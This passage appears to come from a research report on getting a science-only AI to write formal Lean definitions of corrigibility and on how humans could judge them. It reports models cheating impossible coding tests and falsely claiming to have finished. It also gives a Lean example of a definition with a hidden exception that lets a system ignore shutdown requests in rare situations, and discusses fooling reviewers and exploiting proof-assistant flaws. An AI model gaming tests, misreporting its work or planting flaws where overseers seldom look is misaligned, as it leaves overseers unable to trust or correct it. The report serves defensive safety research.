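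A second AI that does model humans could read the whole file and suggest thousands of cases. Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI for a similar job, as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems, and say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. Whether an agent is corrigible depends partly on what people mean by the word, so instead of asking "Is this agent corrigible?", it would be better to ask whether informed people would call the agent corrigible after discussing it. Scientist AI should be well suited to that question because its design separates what people say from what is true. However, the safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers hidden goals, not honest mistakes, and a judge of definitions can do harm through such mistakes. Current language models could already do the job, but in the tests described earlier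 they rarely found every defect in a formal text.

The remaining option is a debate, in which one AI defends the definition, another attacks it, and a human decides who is right. Definitions suit this format well because the attacker can win by presenting a single agent that obviously isn't corrigible, along with a machine-checked proof that it satisfies the definition. The human then judges one agent instead of a long file. But the attacker has to find that agent first, and two copies of the same model may share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate assumes a human can answer the questions that remain at the end, and that experts may disagree about some of them.

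The debaters would have to be systems other than the science-only AI. If developers train copies of it to win debates, they reward it for persuading a human, which teaches it about humans very directly. Alternatively, people could remove persuasion from the process. The science-only AI would look for agents that satisfy the definition in unexpected ways, the kernel would check them, and people would look at the results without replying.

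| Judge | Can detect | What people must trust | Effect on the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | Missing clauses, known mistakes, technical errors in the Lean code | That they understand the AI's concepts | None, if the AI never sees their comments |
| A group pooling known cases | Wrong verdicts, disagreements about the notion | That someone thinks of the important cases and translates them correctly | Small, if the AI sees only some of the cases |
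| A second AI that models humans | Mismatches anywhere in a long file, unusual cases | Its honesty and its understanding of people | The author stays restricted, but the project now includes an AI that models people |
| Two AIs debating before a human | Any flaw that one convincing case can show | That the attacker finds the flaw and the human judges it correctly | Undone if the debaters are copies of the science-only AI |

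These judges work better together than alone. The second AI could search for cases, the group could judge them, and the specialists could check that the Lean descriptions match the cases. People would then rely on the second AI to find problems but not to declare the definition adequate. If the second AI missed a case, the group might still think of it.

### What the AI learns from being corrected

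Once the judges find a mistake, they have to decide how much to tell the AI. A "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits. A page of criticism may carry more than that, and much of it would be about people. A list of case descriptions like the one in this report would also reveal that the AI has overseers, that they can switch it off, and which tricks they already know about.

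In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said that correct results in a subject like physics contain little information about people, but feedback on how the AI reached them contains a lot. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about humans by ten, though he admitted making the number up. For marketing, he thought it would make almost no difference, since the subject is about people anyway. Defining manipulation is closer to marketing than to physics, so even feedback on results alone would teach the AI about people.

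People could limit the leak by answering only "pass" or "fail", but the AI would then have little idea what to fix. It might be better for people to make the repairs themselves, taking over the clause about manipulation and leaving the AI the parts about switches, successors and agents. Some information about people would still reach the AI. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who set them, and Mathlib is full of names and comments that people wrote for one another.

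A definition of agency could also conflict with the other half of the restriction, that the AI should not model itself. An AI that can recognize agents in general might apply the definition to its own behavior if it had some information about that behavior. This is a reason not to include the AI among the test cases.

Withholding feedback doesn't remove all the pressure on the definition. Suppose that every definition the AI produces is wrong, and that each has a 10% chance of getting past the judges. If people keep rejecting definitions and asking for new ones, the chance that a wrong one gets through within 20 attempts is

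$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The AI need not have learned anything, because the judges did the selecting. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a weaker form of the problem with approval, since it happens between versions of a system rather than during training. Judges can reduce it by counting the attempts and testing each new definition on new cases.

### Definitions chosen to mislead

An honest mistake has no particular connection with what the judges check, so they have a fair chance of coming across it. Someone who wants to mislead them puts the flaw where they are unlikely to look. Here is a crude example, which adds an exception to the earlier definition of obedience. The variable `w` now numbers the situations a system might face:

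```lean
def Obedient (stops : ℕ → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ w, w % 1000000 ≠ 7 → stops w true = true
```

The definition lets a system ignore requests in one situation out of every million, the one whose number leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by a million. If people test such a system in 1,000 random situations, they have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it disobey. The same test would almost certainly reveal an honest mistake that affected one situation in a hundred. A reader would notice the odd condition in two lines of code, but could more easily miss it if it were spread over a dozen definitions in a long file.

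A sanity lemma finds the exception immediately, however rare it is:

```lean
theorem always_stops (stops : ℕ → Bool → Bool) :
    Obedient stops → ∀ w, stops w true = true := sorry
```

Nobody can prove this, because it is false. The check works because people wrote it and because it covers every situation, including those they never thought of. But it helps only with requirements that people can already state exactly, which they can do for shutdown but not yet for manipulation. A misleading definition would therefore probably be flawed in how it treats manipulation.

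| Check | Does it still work if the definition is meant to mislead? |
|---|---|
| Kernel check of proofs | Yes, provided people control the statement and the AI can't exploit a weakness in Lean |
| Sanity lemmas | Yes, if people choose them and define every term in them |
| Known cases | Partly, if the AI hasn't seen them, but they miss rare exceptions |
| Round-trip informalization | Only if the translator is independent of the author and sees none of its names or comments |
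| Statement review | Weakly, because the flaw will be where reviewers seldom look |

Carlsmith similarly argues that judges of any research that may be sabotaged need higher standards than those that have served science well. Physicists and biologists have a good record of evaluating one another's work, but they have rarely had to deal with systematic sabotage.

Carlsmith argues that to scheme, or work secretly towards its own goals, an AI must understand its situation and plan for the long term. If the restriction to science held, a science-only AI would know little about its situation. It would also find it hard to guess which flaws people overlook. The restriction should therefore make deliberate deception less likely but honest mistakes about human matters more likely. That could be a good trade-off, since the checks deal better with honest mistakes.

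But an AI can produce a misleading result without any long-term plan. Bowkis and colleagues report that when developers gave their models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Defining corrigibility could also be impossible if the requirements conflict, as the two reasonable expectations about beneficial policies did. To deliver something, an AI might then weaken a requirement but keep its name. People should let the AI answer that no definition meets all the requirements, and ask it for a proof, which Lean can check.

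The restriction also doesn't protect Lean itself. Fooling a proof assistant, unlike fooling a person, requires no knowledge of people, only of logic and programming, which a science-only AI would know extremely well. Tao's warning about malicious metaprogramming still applies, and other proof assistants have had flaws that let users prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Agda's developers, for example, had recorded 83 such flaws by 2026, and 9 were still open. People should therefore write the main statements themselves and refuse any file from the AI that introduces new notation or runs its own code.
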